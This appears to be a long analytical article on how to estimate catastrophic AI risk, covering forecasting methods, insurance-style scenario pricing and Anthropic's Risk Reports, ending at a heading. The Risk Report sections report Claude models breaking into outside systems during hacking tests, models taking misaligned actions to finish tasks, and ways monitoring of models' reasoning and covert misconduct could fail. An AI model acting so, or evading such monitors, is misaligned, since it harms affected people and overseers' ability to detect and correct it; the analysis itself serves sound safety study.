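A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy at very low probabilities, because forecasting scores are often based on the square of the error. If an event's true chance is 50% and a forecaster says 59%, the error adds 0.09 squared, or 0.0081, to the expected penalty. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, it adds 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. The second forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but it adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty. A model could therefore rank first overall while making tenfold errors on every rare event.

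Forecasters will probably never get useful feedback on the catastrophe questions. If a tenth of humanity dies, no one will score the forecasts, and if no such catastrophe occurs by 2030, that outcome will be almost equally consistent with forecasts of 0.08%, 0.47% and 1%.

Researchers can also look for earlier events that ought to change a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about possible warning signs. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each sign was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. For example, suppose a forecaster puts that risk at 1% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the risk to 5%. To be consistent, the forecaster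 must lower the estimate to about 0.56% if the sign doesn't appear.

The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, but it provided only about 6% of the information that a perfect indicator would. On average, the questions due to be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, though this is early evidence from eight people. Once such questions are answered, researchers could check whether forecasters revise their views when they said they would, long before 2100.

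Another objection is that the models' training data include years of expert argument about AI risk, and a web search can turn up LEAP's results. Agreement between AIRO and LEAP would therefore be weak confirmation of either. AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's, so the models aren't just repeating the panel's median, but they may be blending it with more pessimistic published estimates. The four models also come from only two companies and probably share much of their training data, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence.

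AIRO's models are also estimating the danger from systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues saw the same circularity in using Claude to estimate cyber risk. A developer's training might have taught a model to talk about AI risk in a particular way, even if the developer didn't intend to skew its answers. The launch figures don't suggest that the models all understate the danger, since their estimates are higher than the human experts' at every date the two groups share. But the true risk might be even higher, so this comparison can't rule out understatement.

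The most concrete weakness is in forecasting AI progress. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Repeated misses of this kind may all result from progress being faster than forecasters assumed, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of unrelated misses. But catastrophe forecasts also depend on the assumed speed of progress. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, and faster progress means more risk, then their risk estimates are probably too low.

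### Forecasts that depend on policy

Forecasters can also make their forecasts conditional on things governments control. The launch paper for AIRO includes some preliminary forecasts of this kind. An earlier example is a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held in 2023 for about 20 professional forecasters and specialists. The participants began with four scenarios for 2030, identified developments that might lead to each, and estimated probabilities with and without particular policies.

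Participants gave a 90% chance that, with no new rules, AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model. Their forecast fell to 67% if the government restricted models' access to their own programming interfaces, and to 60% if it also banned releasing the most powerful models as open-weight. However, they gave the access restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. Weighting the 67% and 90% forecasts by that chance gives about 88%, so the expected reduction in risk from the restrictions is less than two points, compared with 23 if they were certain to be adopted.

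Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person could shift a median noticeably. The group gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, defined broadly as any disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Its median forecast for the death of over 10% of humanity by 2030 was 2%, nearly seven times LEAP's 0.3% for almost the same event. The workshop's forecasts covered about seven years and LEAP's covered four and a half, which explains only a small part of the difference.

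A larger problem is that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a policy's effect. A government might restrict access because self-improving agents already looked dangerous. Risk would then be high in the scenarios with the restriction, and the policy would look less effective than it was. LEAP's fivefold increase has the same problem. Rapid progress is probably more likely when developers are racing and cutting corners, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily divide the risk by five.

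Forecasters can better estimate a factor's causal effect by holding other factors fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI models. To test how well the models would do this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI models on ordinary conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on unconditional ones. The experts Alexander spoke to still ranked the models below top superforecasters. AIRO's 1.42 multiplier is also a conditional forecast, so it deserves less confidence than the 0.47% it multiplies.

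## Scenario writing combined with insurance pricing

Forecasters can only estimate the probability of events that someone has thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes an institution that would keep identifying new ones. One team would regularly write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

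In August 2026 Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors called on the US government to run an exercise of this kind, based on one in which insurers estimate the cost of imaginary terrorist attacks. Carpenter, the lead author, is a professor of government at Harvard.

### One round of the process

Each round begins with a scenario that specifies the actors, the place, the time and the chain of events. Ideally it includes at least one point where a different decision by a person or an AI system would have prevented the disaster, because a safeguard could be added there. The underwriters estimate the scenario's probability and the losses it would cause. They also update their estimates for disasters that have occurred. The writing team adds the new figures to a running total, publishes them with the scenario and starts on the next one.

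Separating the writers from the underwriters means that the people who invent a story don't also judge how plausible it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the two groups to learn from each other over time, but they leave this learning out of their mathematical model and treat the rounds as independent.

### What the estimator adds up

The model sorts catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one. The model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario, so events never return to the unimagined class.

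For each type of catastrophe, the expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Analysts can calculate both from records if that type of event has happened before, and they use the underwriters' estimates if it has only been imagined. The "process-knowable risk estimator" is the sum of the expected yearly losses across both classes. It leaves out catastrophes no one has imagined, as well as harm that builds up slowly, so it would largely miss a gradual loss of control.

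Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Source of loss | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events (two in 20 years, costing $3 billion and $5 billion) | 0.1 | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Imagined scenario A | 0.01 | $30 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Imagined scenario B | 0.002 | $200 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Process-knowable risk | | | $1.1 billion |

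An analyst who looks only at past events estimates the risk at $0.4 billion. In practice, most analysts pick up some ideas about future disasters without a formal exercise, so the model adds a fraction of the imagined risk to their estimate. If that fraction is a quarter, the estimate is $0.4 billion plus a quarter of $0.7 billion, or $0.575 billion, which is $0.525 billion less than the process-knowable figure. The gap shrinks if informal thinking improves, so the model implies that organised scenario writing is most valuable at the beginning.

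The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If scenarios A and B cost exactly the amounts in the table, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $1.3 billion for past events alone and $9.5 billion with the scenarios included. The analyst's estimate is therefore even further off for the chance of a ruinous year than for the average loss.

Averaging the losses from earlier terrorist attacks, for example, could not have predicted what the attacks of September 2001 would cost insurers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, those attacks cost property insurers about four times as much as the rest of the 20 largest terrorist attacks combined.

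### When history alone does better

Carpenter and colleagues measure the "bias" of the history-only estimate against the process-knowable estimate, not against the true risk. Adding the expected losses from imagined events always raises the total, so by this measure the history-only estimate is always too low. The higher estimate is closer to the truth only if the underwriters are roughly right, and the model assumes that the errors in their loss estimates average to zero.

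Suppose instead that the true combined expected loss from scenarios A and B is $0.1 billion a year, not $0.7 billion. The correct total is then $0.5 billion, so the history-only estimate is too low by $0.1 billion and the process-knowable estimate is too high by $0.6 billion. In general, leaving a scenario out gives a smaller error than including it if the underwriters' estimate is more than twice the true value, and a factor of two is a small error when estimating losses from an event that has never happened.

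The true total, however, also includes catastrophes that nobody has imagined. If these added another $0.6 billion a year, the inflated estimate would happen to be right. But nobody could know that, and a coincidence would be a poor reason to trust the underwriters.

The paper examines one kind of exaggeration, a scenario so alarming that the resulting risk estimate would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. If writers and underwriters both overestimate the danger, an analyst who ignores the scenario may avoid a false alarm. This is most likely in the early rounds, when a single estimate has the most influence. If underwriters grow more sceptical as scenarios grow more extreme, they correct the exaggeration. The model assumes this scepticism, so it can't show that real underwriters would have it.

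The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new exploit, and that a failure in the power grid could spread to finance. They argue that the case for writing scenarios still holds without this assumption, which seems right, although the totals would have to be calculated differently.

It is less clear how to combine several scenarios of the same type, because the paper's formulas add the rounds in one place and average them in another. Adding makes sense for separate events, but repeated estimates of the same event should be averaged. For example, if ten possible attacks on ten cities each have a 0.1% yearly chance, the chance of at least one is about 1%, but averaging would give 0.1%. A related problem is that a story set on a particular street on a particular morning has almost no chance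 of coming true exactly, so underwriters have to estimate the chance of something similar. Their estimate will depend on what they count as similar.

The paper offers a rule for deciding when to stop, which PRA for AI leaves open. The institution should run another round if the expected benefits, such as better estimates and new ideas for safeguards, exceed the cost of writing and pricing the scenario. But applying this rule requires someone to guess the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet.

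### How insurers price imaginary attacks

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers generally stopped covering terrorism because the risk looked too high for the premiums they charged, according to the US Government Accountability Office. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage. Once the industry's terrorism losses pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. It can recover the money later through surcharges on commercial policies.

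Every year since 2017, the U.S. Treasury has also asked insurers what a hypothetical attack would cost them. Its *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) described a physical attack on data centres in Virginia combined with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The Treasury specified how badly the buildings were damaged, what share of the insured workers died and how quickly the cloud service returned. Each insurer worked out how much its own policies would pay and how the bill would be split between the insurer, its customers, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.

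The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the answers, which total about $14.6 billion, including about $12.9 billion from cyber policies. The total for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, was about $1.5 billion.

The form has no question about how likely the attack is. An association of mutual insurers told the Treasury that terrorism is fundamentally uninsurable, partly because insurers can't predict when attacks will occur. The probabilities in the Treasury's report come from a separate exercise in which officials ran a cyber risk model 10,000 times for each of three scenarios. For a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system, the model gave insured losses of at least $3.3 billion once in 100 years and at least $49.2 billion once in 1,000 years.

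The terrorism exercise is therefore a precedent for only half of the proposal. It shows that insurers can estimate their losses when someone else describes the damage. *Dark Speculation* also requires them to estimate probabilities, which is the harder task for AI risks. An AI exercise would also need someone else to supply the damage assumptions, because insurers know which buildings and businesses they cover but have no special knowledge of how far a misaligned AI system could spread.

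### What is known about accuracy

In its account of its modelling, the Treasury does not compare any projected loss with the cost of a real attack. Carpenter et al. (2026) write that the programme checks its estimates against similar ones from the states, but the check the Treasury describes compares the premiums insurers report to it with those they report to state regulators. That can expose careless reporting, but it does not test whether an attack on data centres would cost $14.6 billion.

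The answers also don't form a trend, because the scenario has been new each year (Federal Register, 2026). The tenfold rise from Newark to Virginia reflects a different attack rather than an increase in danger. New scenarios widen the coverage, which is the aim of *Dark Speculation*, but an AI version could also repeat one old scenario every year to see whether the estimates change.

Insured losses can also be a small part of total losses. The Treasury cites estimates that WannaCry, a ransomware attack that hit about 300,000 computers in 2017, cost the world $4 billion, of which insurers paid only $60 million. The terrorism projections count deaths mainly through workers' compensation, so they could show low losses for an attack that killed mostly people who weren't at work.

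### The version for AI

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks, such as a financial meltdown, an infrastructure collapse or AI-assisted terrorism. They argue that insurers already study many of the kinds of losses these would cause. A long power cut, for example, closes the same factories whether or not AI caused it. They add that existing war games about AI don't produce systematic estimates of the damage.

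The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, which is very little for information about disasters on this scale. That figure excludes insurers' time. The Treasury estimates that the whole form takes about 90 hours to complete, though many of its questions are unrelated to the scenario.

The essay also argues that compulsory participation makes the results more reliable. It compares an estimated 700 or more insurers in the 2017 exercise with the 57 firms that took part in scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. This overstates the difference, because the Treasury doesn't require small insurers to answer the scenario question. Each insurer also estimates only its own losses, so extra participants cover more of the market but don't provide independent estimates of the same loss. Moody's, a risk analytics company, is developing a tool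 to help with the calculations, and if most insurers bought it, any errors in the tool would affect all their estimates.

### Exaggeration and incentives

A team paid to imagine catastrophes will produce frightening scenarios, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues reply that underwriters would give the least plausible scenarios little weight, so the exercise could even calm people down. This is reasonable, but the terrorism programme provides no evidence for it, because its insurers never say how plausible an attack is. Organisers could test the claim by including events whose frequency is known, such as large storms, and checking whether the underwriters overestimate how often they happen.

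The essay describes underwriters as people who practise with money at stake. This is true of their ordinary work, where an insurer loses money on claims if it sets prices too low and loses customers if it sets them too high. In the government exercise, an insurer faces no similar loss for a wrong answer. The Treasury also receives the answers in aggregated or anonymised form, so the public can't learn which insurers estimate well.

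Insurers may also have reasons to prefer a particular answer. Those commenting on the terrorism programme broadly want Congress to renew it before it expires at the end of 2027, and large projected losses help their case. A company that wants to exclude AI risk from its policies might prefer a high estimate, and one hoping to sell AI cover a low one. There is no sign that insurers have skewed their answers on terrorism, but nobody has a real attack to check them against.

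In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues for requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. This works only for losses that an insurer could pay.

### Losses too large to insure

The terrorism programme has a cap of $100 billion a year, above which neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay. The Delphi study's catastrophic level begins at the same figure. At $10 million per death, the ratio that PRA for AI mostly uses, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, or 100 times the cap. An insurer deciding how much capital to hold has little reason to distinguish between disasters whose losses are all far above its maximum payout.

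Insurers are already wary of covering AI losses much smaller than a catastrophe. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, attributes this to a lack of data on how often losses occur and how large they are. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. Another think tank, FDD (2026), argues that the federal terrorism insurance programme doesn't suit even cyber risk, which it says needs a separate programme.

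Carpenter's proposal doesn't depend on solving this, because insurers can estimate a loss without having to cover it. The U.S. Treasury apparently modelled one case, an attack on nuclear plants, separately from the insurers' answers. The loss was more than $240 billion, well above the cap. But insurers' experience helps less the further a scenario goes beyond what they cover. They can probably assess a week-long cloud failure well, but are probably no better than anyone else at assessing an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

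### Scenarios that help attackers

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people might learn from published catastrophe scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the behaviour people had prepared for and do something they had not imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would mean sharing less information.

The terrorism exercise suggests a compromise. To estimate losses, insurers mostly need to know the end state, such as which services fail and for how long, so the organisers of an AI exercise could publish that without explaining how anyone caused it. To estimate the probability, though, underwriters must judge each step leading to that end state, as must anyone looking for the best place to put a safeguard. The organisers could show those steps only to vetted underwriters and safety staff, but outsiders would then find it much harder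 to check the probabilities.

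## Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports

Underwriters pricing an imagined AI disaster would have to guess how well a developer's safeguards work. The developer can make a better-informed estimate from its own test results, usage logs and records of past mistakes, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes such an assessment every few months. *Risk Report: February 2026* was the first. *Risk Report: August 2026*, published on 14 August, appears to be the latest as of early December, and the next is due by mid-February 2027.

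The format began as a trial run in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic assessed the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used almost the same phrase for two of its four ratings.

### The reporting rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for Risk Reports. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it, as it did four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December.

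The policy requires a report every three to six months. Anthropic had already lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in 2024, because three months gave its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

Each report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model in public use on that date. It must also cover any internal-only model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly more risk, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own qualifies automatically.

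Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model, without waiting for the next Risk Report, in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those models, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic published a single-model report on Mythos Preview in April 2026, between the two periodic reports. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and the 30 days start from its finding, which could come well after staff start using the model.

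For each threat model, Anthropic must present evidence of what its models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, and judge how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and review any safeguards that changed or differed from the previous report's description.

If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Small additions can still accumulate into a large risk under these rules, but Anthropic must acknowledge that the total is large.

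Anthropic can redact text for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. Anthropic says no model has crossed that threshold, so the rule has not yet applied. The Trust can also request a review but did not do so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). METR reviewed parts of both reports anyway.

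### Four ratings, six months apart

The February report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, by which time Anthropic had two much more capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it calls Model 2.

| Threat model | February | August | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty after security incidents |
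| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | More capable models and less informative tests |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (Anthropic now says low) | Low | A safeguard gap that already existed in February |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low | No change in the label, but a narrower threshold |

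The list omits cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers them. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, and the Delphi panel might too, since it put weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. Anthropic may have left them out partly because it sets a high bar for a catastrophe. Its policy mentions "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and gives no number of deaths or dollar amount.

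### Why the misalignment rating rose

In the first threat model, an AI system with broad access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. In February Anthropic called this sabotage and gave an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the scale it had in mind.

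The February rating depended on two judgments about Opus 4.6. Anthropic believed that the model did not consistently pursue dangerous goals, and that it wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the tests behind that belief.

In August Anthropic raised the rating, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A Benzinga story on Webull adds that Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

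Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as writing that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown, and that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company did not conclude that its models were more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A fourth break-in, which Anthropic discovered in August, supports this reading. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that received a "very low" rating the following month. At least some of the evidence for a higher rating was already in Anthropic's logs in February, but nobody had found it.

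Mowshowitz thinks the real problem is that Anthropic might not notice if a model misbehaved. Much of the case for low risk assumes that it would, but about 141,000 test runs may have had unintended internet access before a review revealed it. Anthropic then ran a wider search. It scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe, which is fairly good evidence that such break-ins are rare. It is weaker evidence that subtler misconduct is rare, because subtler misconduct leaves no web address to search for.

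### The argument as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It splits an overall claim, such as "the risk is low", into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Readers can then see which claim they doubt and what depends on it. Anthropic's policy moved towards this approach in 2026, after the company found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

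Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the August report has eight main claims. Anthropic first separates known from unknown misalignment, then divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some. For each type, it asks how much harm to expect and whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

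| Type of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Deliberately built in by someone | Low risk | Included in the low rating |

These judgments make up six of the eight claims. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to happen. It lists eight pathways, from half-hearted work on safety research to interference with decisions in major governments. The remaining claim, which comes first in the report and supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and carry out serious misconduct without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect.

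An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk estimate depends on that claim. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model has unknown, pervasive misalignment, a 10% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.025%. Now suppose the model would be good at hiding its misalignment. Clean test results are then much weaker evidence, so the chance of misalignment rises to 5%, and the chance that safeguards fail rises to 90%. The risk becomes 0.45%, which is 18 times as high.

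If there is a 10% chance that the model is good at hiding, the combined risk is about 0.07%, and two-thirds of that risk comes from the case in which it is. An assessor would therefore learn more from checking the claim about covert capabilities than from refining any of the others. The report's format makes this easy to see, which is one of its strengths.

Some of the evidence for this claim has weakened. Anthropic monitors its models for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. This works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning, because otherwise a model may learn to write whatever scores well. The August report discloses that errors exposed the reasoning to scoring in 5.1% of the affected kind of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed nearly all of these errors and then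 found others. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument also include that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks and that their abilities could change suddenly.

Another part of the argument is that a model would probably have to try several times to do serious damage, while Anthropic would need to catch it only once. If monitoring catches one attempt in five and the model needs ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 89%, assuming each attempt has an independent chance of discovery. But monitors that miss one attempt may well miss similar ones too, just as a shared defect can disable every backup in a reactor.

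Mowshowitz accepts most of the conclusions but says that reading the arguments made him slightly less confident, because he had expected stronger ones. He objects most to the claim that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic both chose the pathways and designed defences against them, so its success on those eight is weak evidence that it could handle a ninth that nobody listed. He also points out an inconsistency in the ratings. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", the total can't be "very low", since a total is at least as large as any of its parts. On that reasoning, the August rating would have been "low" even without the break-ins.

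### Model 2

Developers usually publish a safety assessment when they release a model, so the public may never learn about a model used only internally. Anthropic says that Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that it has no plans to release it. According to Mowshowitz, the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress, but its lead is larger on a test of research work.

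Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse much more than the risk from misalignment. Members of the public can't ask Model 2 for help with a weapon, but Anthropic's staff give models access to sensitive systems and have them help build later models. Anthropic thinks that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from this internal use than from customers' use. It therefore analyses Model 2 alongside Mythos 5 in the misalignment section.

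Before staff could use Model 2 widely, Anthropic reviewed it and tried it in a few better-controlled settings. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Much of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal use may be the most dangerous part. He also worries about theft, which would let outsiders use an internal-only model without safeguards. Anthropic protects Model 2 at the same security level as weaker models, a level not designed to stop a major state's hackers.

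Internal-only models may soon matter more. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models. During the pause, Risk Reports and single-model updates may be the public's main source of information about Anthropic's most capable systems.

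### Automated research and saturated tests

The second threat model is about AI that speeds up research, especially AI research, so much that it upsets the balance of power or lets systems with dangerous goals escape human control. Anthropic's capability threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to the research doubles the pace of AI progress.

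In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "very low" because Opus 4.6, though good at long software tasks, was far from able to automate the research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic also admitted in a February note on its policy page that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

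By August, models had begun to reach the top scores on the company's most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer show that a model lacked an ability. The "very low" rating had relied on that kind of evidence.

CoBench is one test that models have not yet saturated. It measures how often they can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, but nobody can check this until a model reaches that score. The sample leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these scores understate how much everyday work the models can do.

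The rest of the evidence comes from trend lines and people's opinions. Anthropic believes that AI is speeding up the company's progress, but by less than a factor of two. According to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers think that models could fully replace junior staff within several months. There is even less evidence for other fields, and the estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% comes from a single interviewee.

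Anthropic also changed the definition of crossing the threshold between the two reports. In April it specified that "doubling" refers to the overall pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. A week before the August report's coverage date, version 3.4 added that the pace must double relative to earlier progress, not relative to what humans would now achieve without AI. Suppose AI progress used to be ninefold a year. Doubling that pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. If human researchers had used up the easier ideas and would now manage only a threefold improvement alone, AI help that restored the ninefold rate would double their pace but would not meet the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before.

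Anthropic says it changed the threshold because it should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace is not. The most acute version it worries about is an improvement of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in one year. The reasoning is sensible, and on Anthropic's own estimates the change may have made no difference to the result. But "threshold not met" in August refers to a different threshold from the one in February. Mowshowitz now expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should be far more reluctant to do so, even when following the original rule looks foolish.

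### A rating corrected after the fact

The two weapons ratings cover attackers with different resources and aims. The non-novel threat model covers individuals or small groups with basic technical training who use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In February Anthropic considered this risk very low, mainly because of its safeguards. The most important are classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous exchanges.

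The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those filters. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026, they did not cover contractors who gave feedback on the models' answers. Around 50,000 people took part in the unfiltered exchanges. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed the gap and judged its past performance more harshly, saying that the February rating should have been "low".

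The published labels rise from "very low" to "low", but there is no rise once the February label is corrected. The danger from this gap fell between the two reports because Anthropic closed it in April. Over the same period, its models became more capable, which increased the risk. The label "low" is too broad to show which effect was larger.

Probably few of the contractors wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic and Mowshowitz worry more that a gap of this size could go unnoticed for 11 months, so there may be others. The February assessment estimated the risk assuming the safeguards worked as described. An estimate that also allowed for undiscovered failures would have been higher. The same is probably true for any developer that rates its own safeguards without an independent check that they are switched on.

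### Novel weapons and the meaning of "low"

The other weapons threat model covers better-resourced teams that use AI to develop a new weapon that could do more damage than Covid-19. Anthropic rated this risk "low" in both reports, even though the models had improved a great deal. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give such a team meaningful help. By August its evidence included trials of how much the models helped people with biological work, comparisons with experts and the experts' impressions. Mowshowitz thinks the results for Mythos 5 showed considerable uplift and that Anthropic put too much weight on the model's poor strategic judgment. But he credits the company with applying very strict filters to biology.

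The threshold for this threat model changed in May. AI now crosses it if it can stand in for the few specialists whose skills such a project would need. That may be the most likely route to a novel weapon, but AI could help in some other way without crossing the threshold.

This is also the one place where Anthropic gives enough numbers to show what "low" might mean. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

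The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic also notes that a 1% yearly chance of another event like Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year. It thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. The expected damage would then be perhaps a billion dollars a year at the bottom of the range and hundreds of billions at the top, and most people would not call both of those low.

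For the other threat models, readers have only verbal labels. Neither the policy nor the February summary defines "very low" or "low", so it isn't clear whether the labels describe a probability or an expected amount of harm, or what period they cover. PRA for AI's likelihood bands are also wide, but they have defined limits. Some of Anthropic's labels are hard even to rank. "Very low" is presumably lower than "very low but not negligible", but nothing in the summary confirms this.

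The baseline for measuring risk is also confusing. In February, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Most writers use the term for the total risk from a single system, and version 3.4 of the policy uses it for the risk that remains after safeguards. The February summary gives each threat model one label without specifying whether the label refers to absolute or marginal risk.

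Anthropic says its staff have no agreed probability for the dangers of automated research, and a verbal rating avoids hiding that disagreement behind a single figure such as 0.3%. But the company could also avoid this by publishing a wide probability range for each threat model, as it nearly does for novel weapons, along with the period and the definition of harm. Later reports could then show whether the middle of the range had moved or only its width had changed. The misalignment rating rose because of greater uncertainty, which few people who read only the headline would have guessed.

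### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

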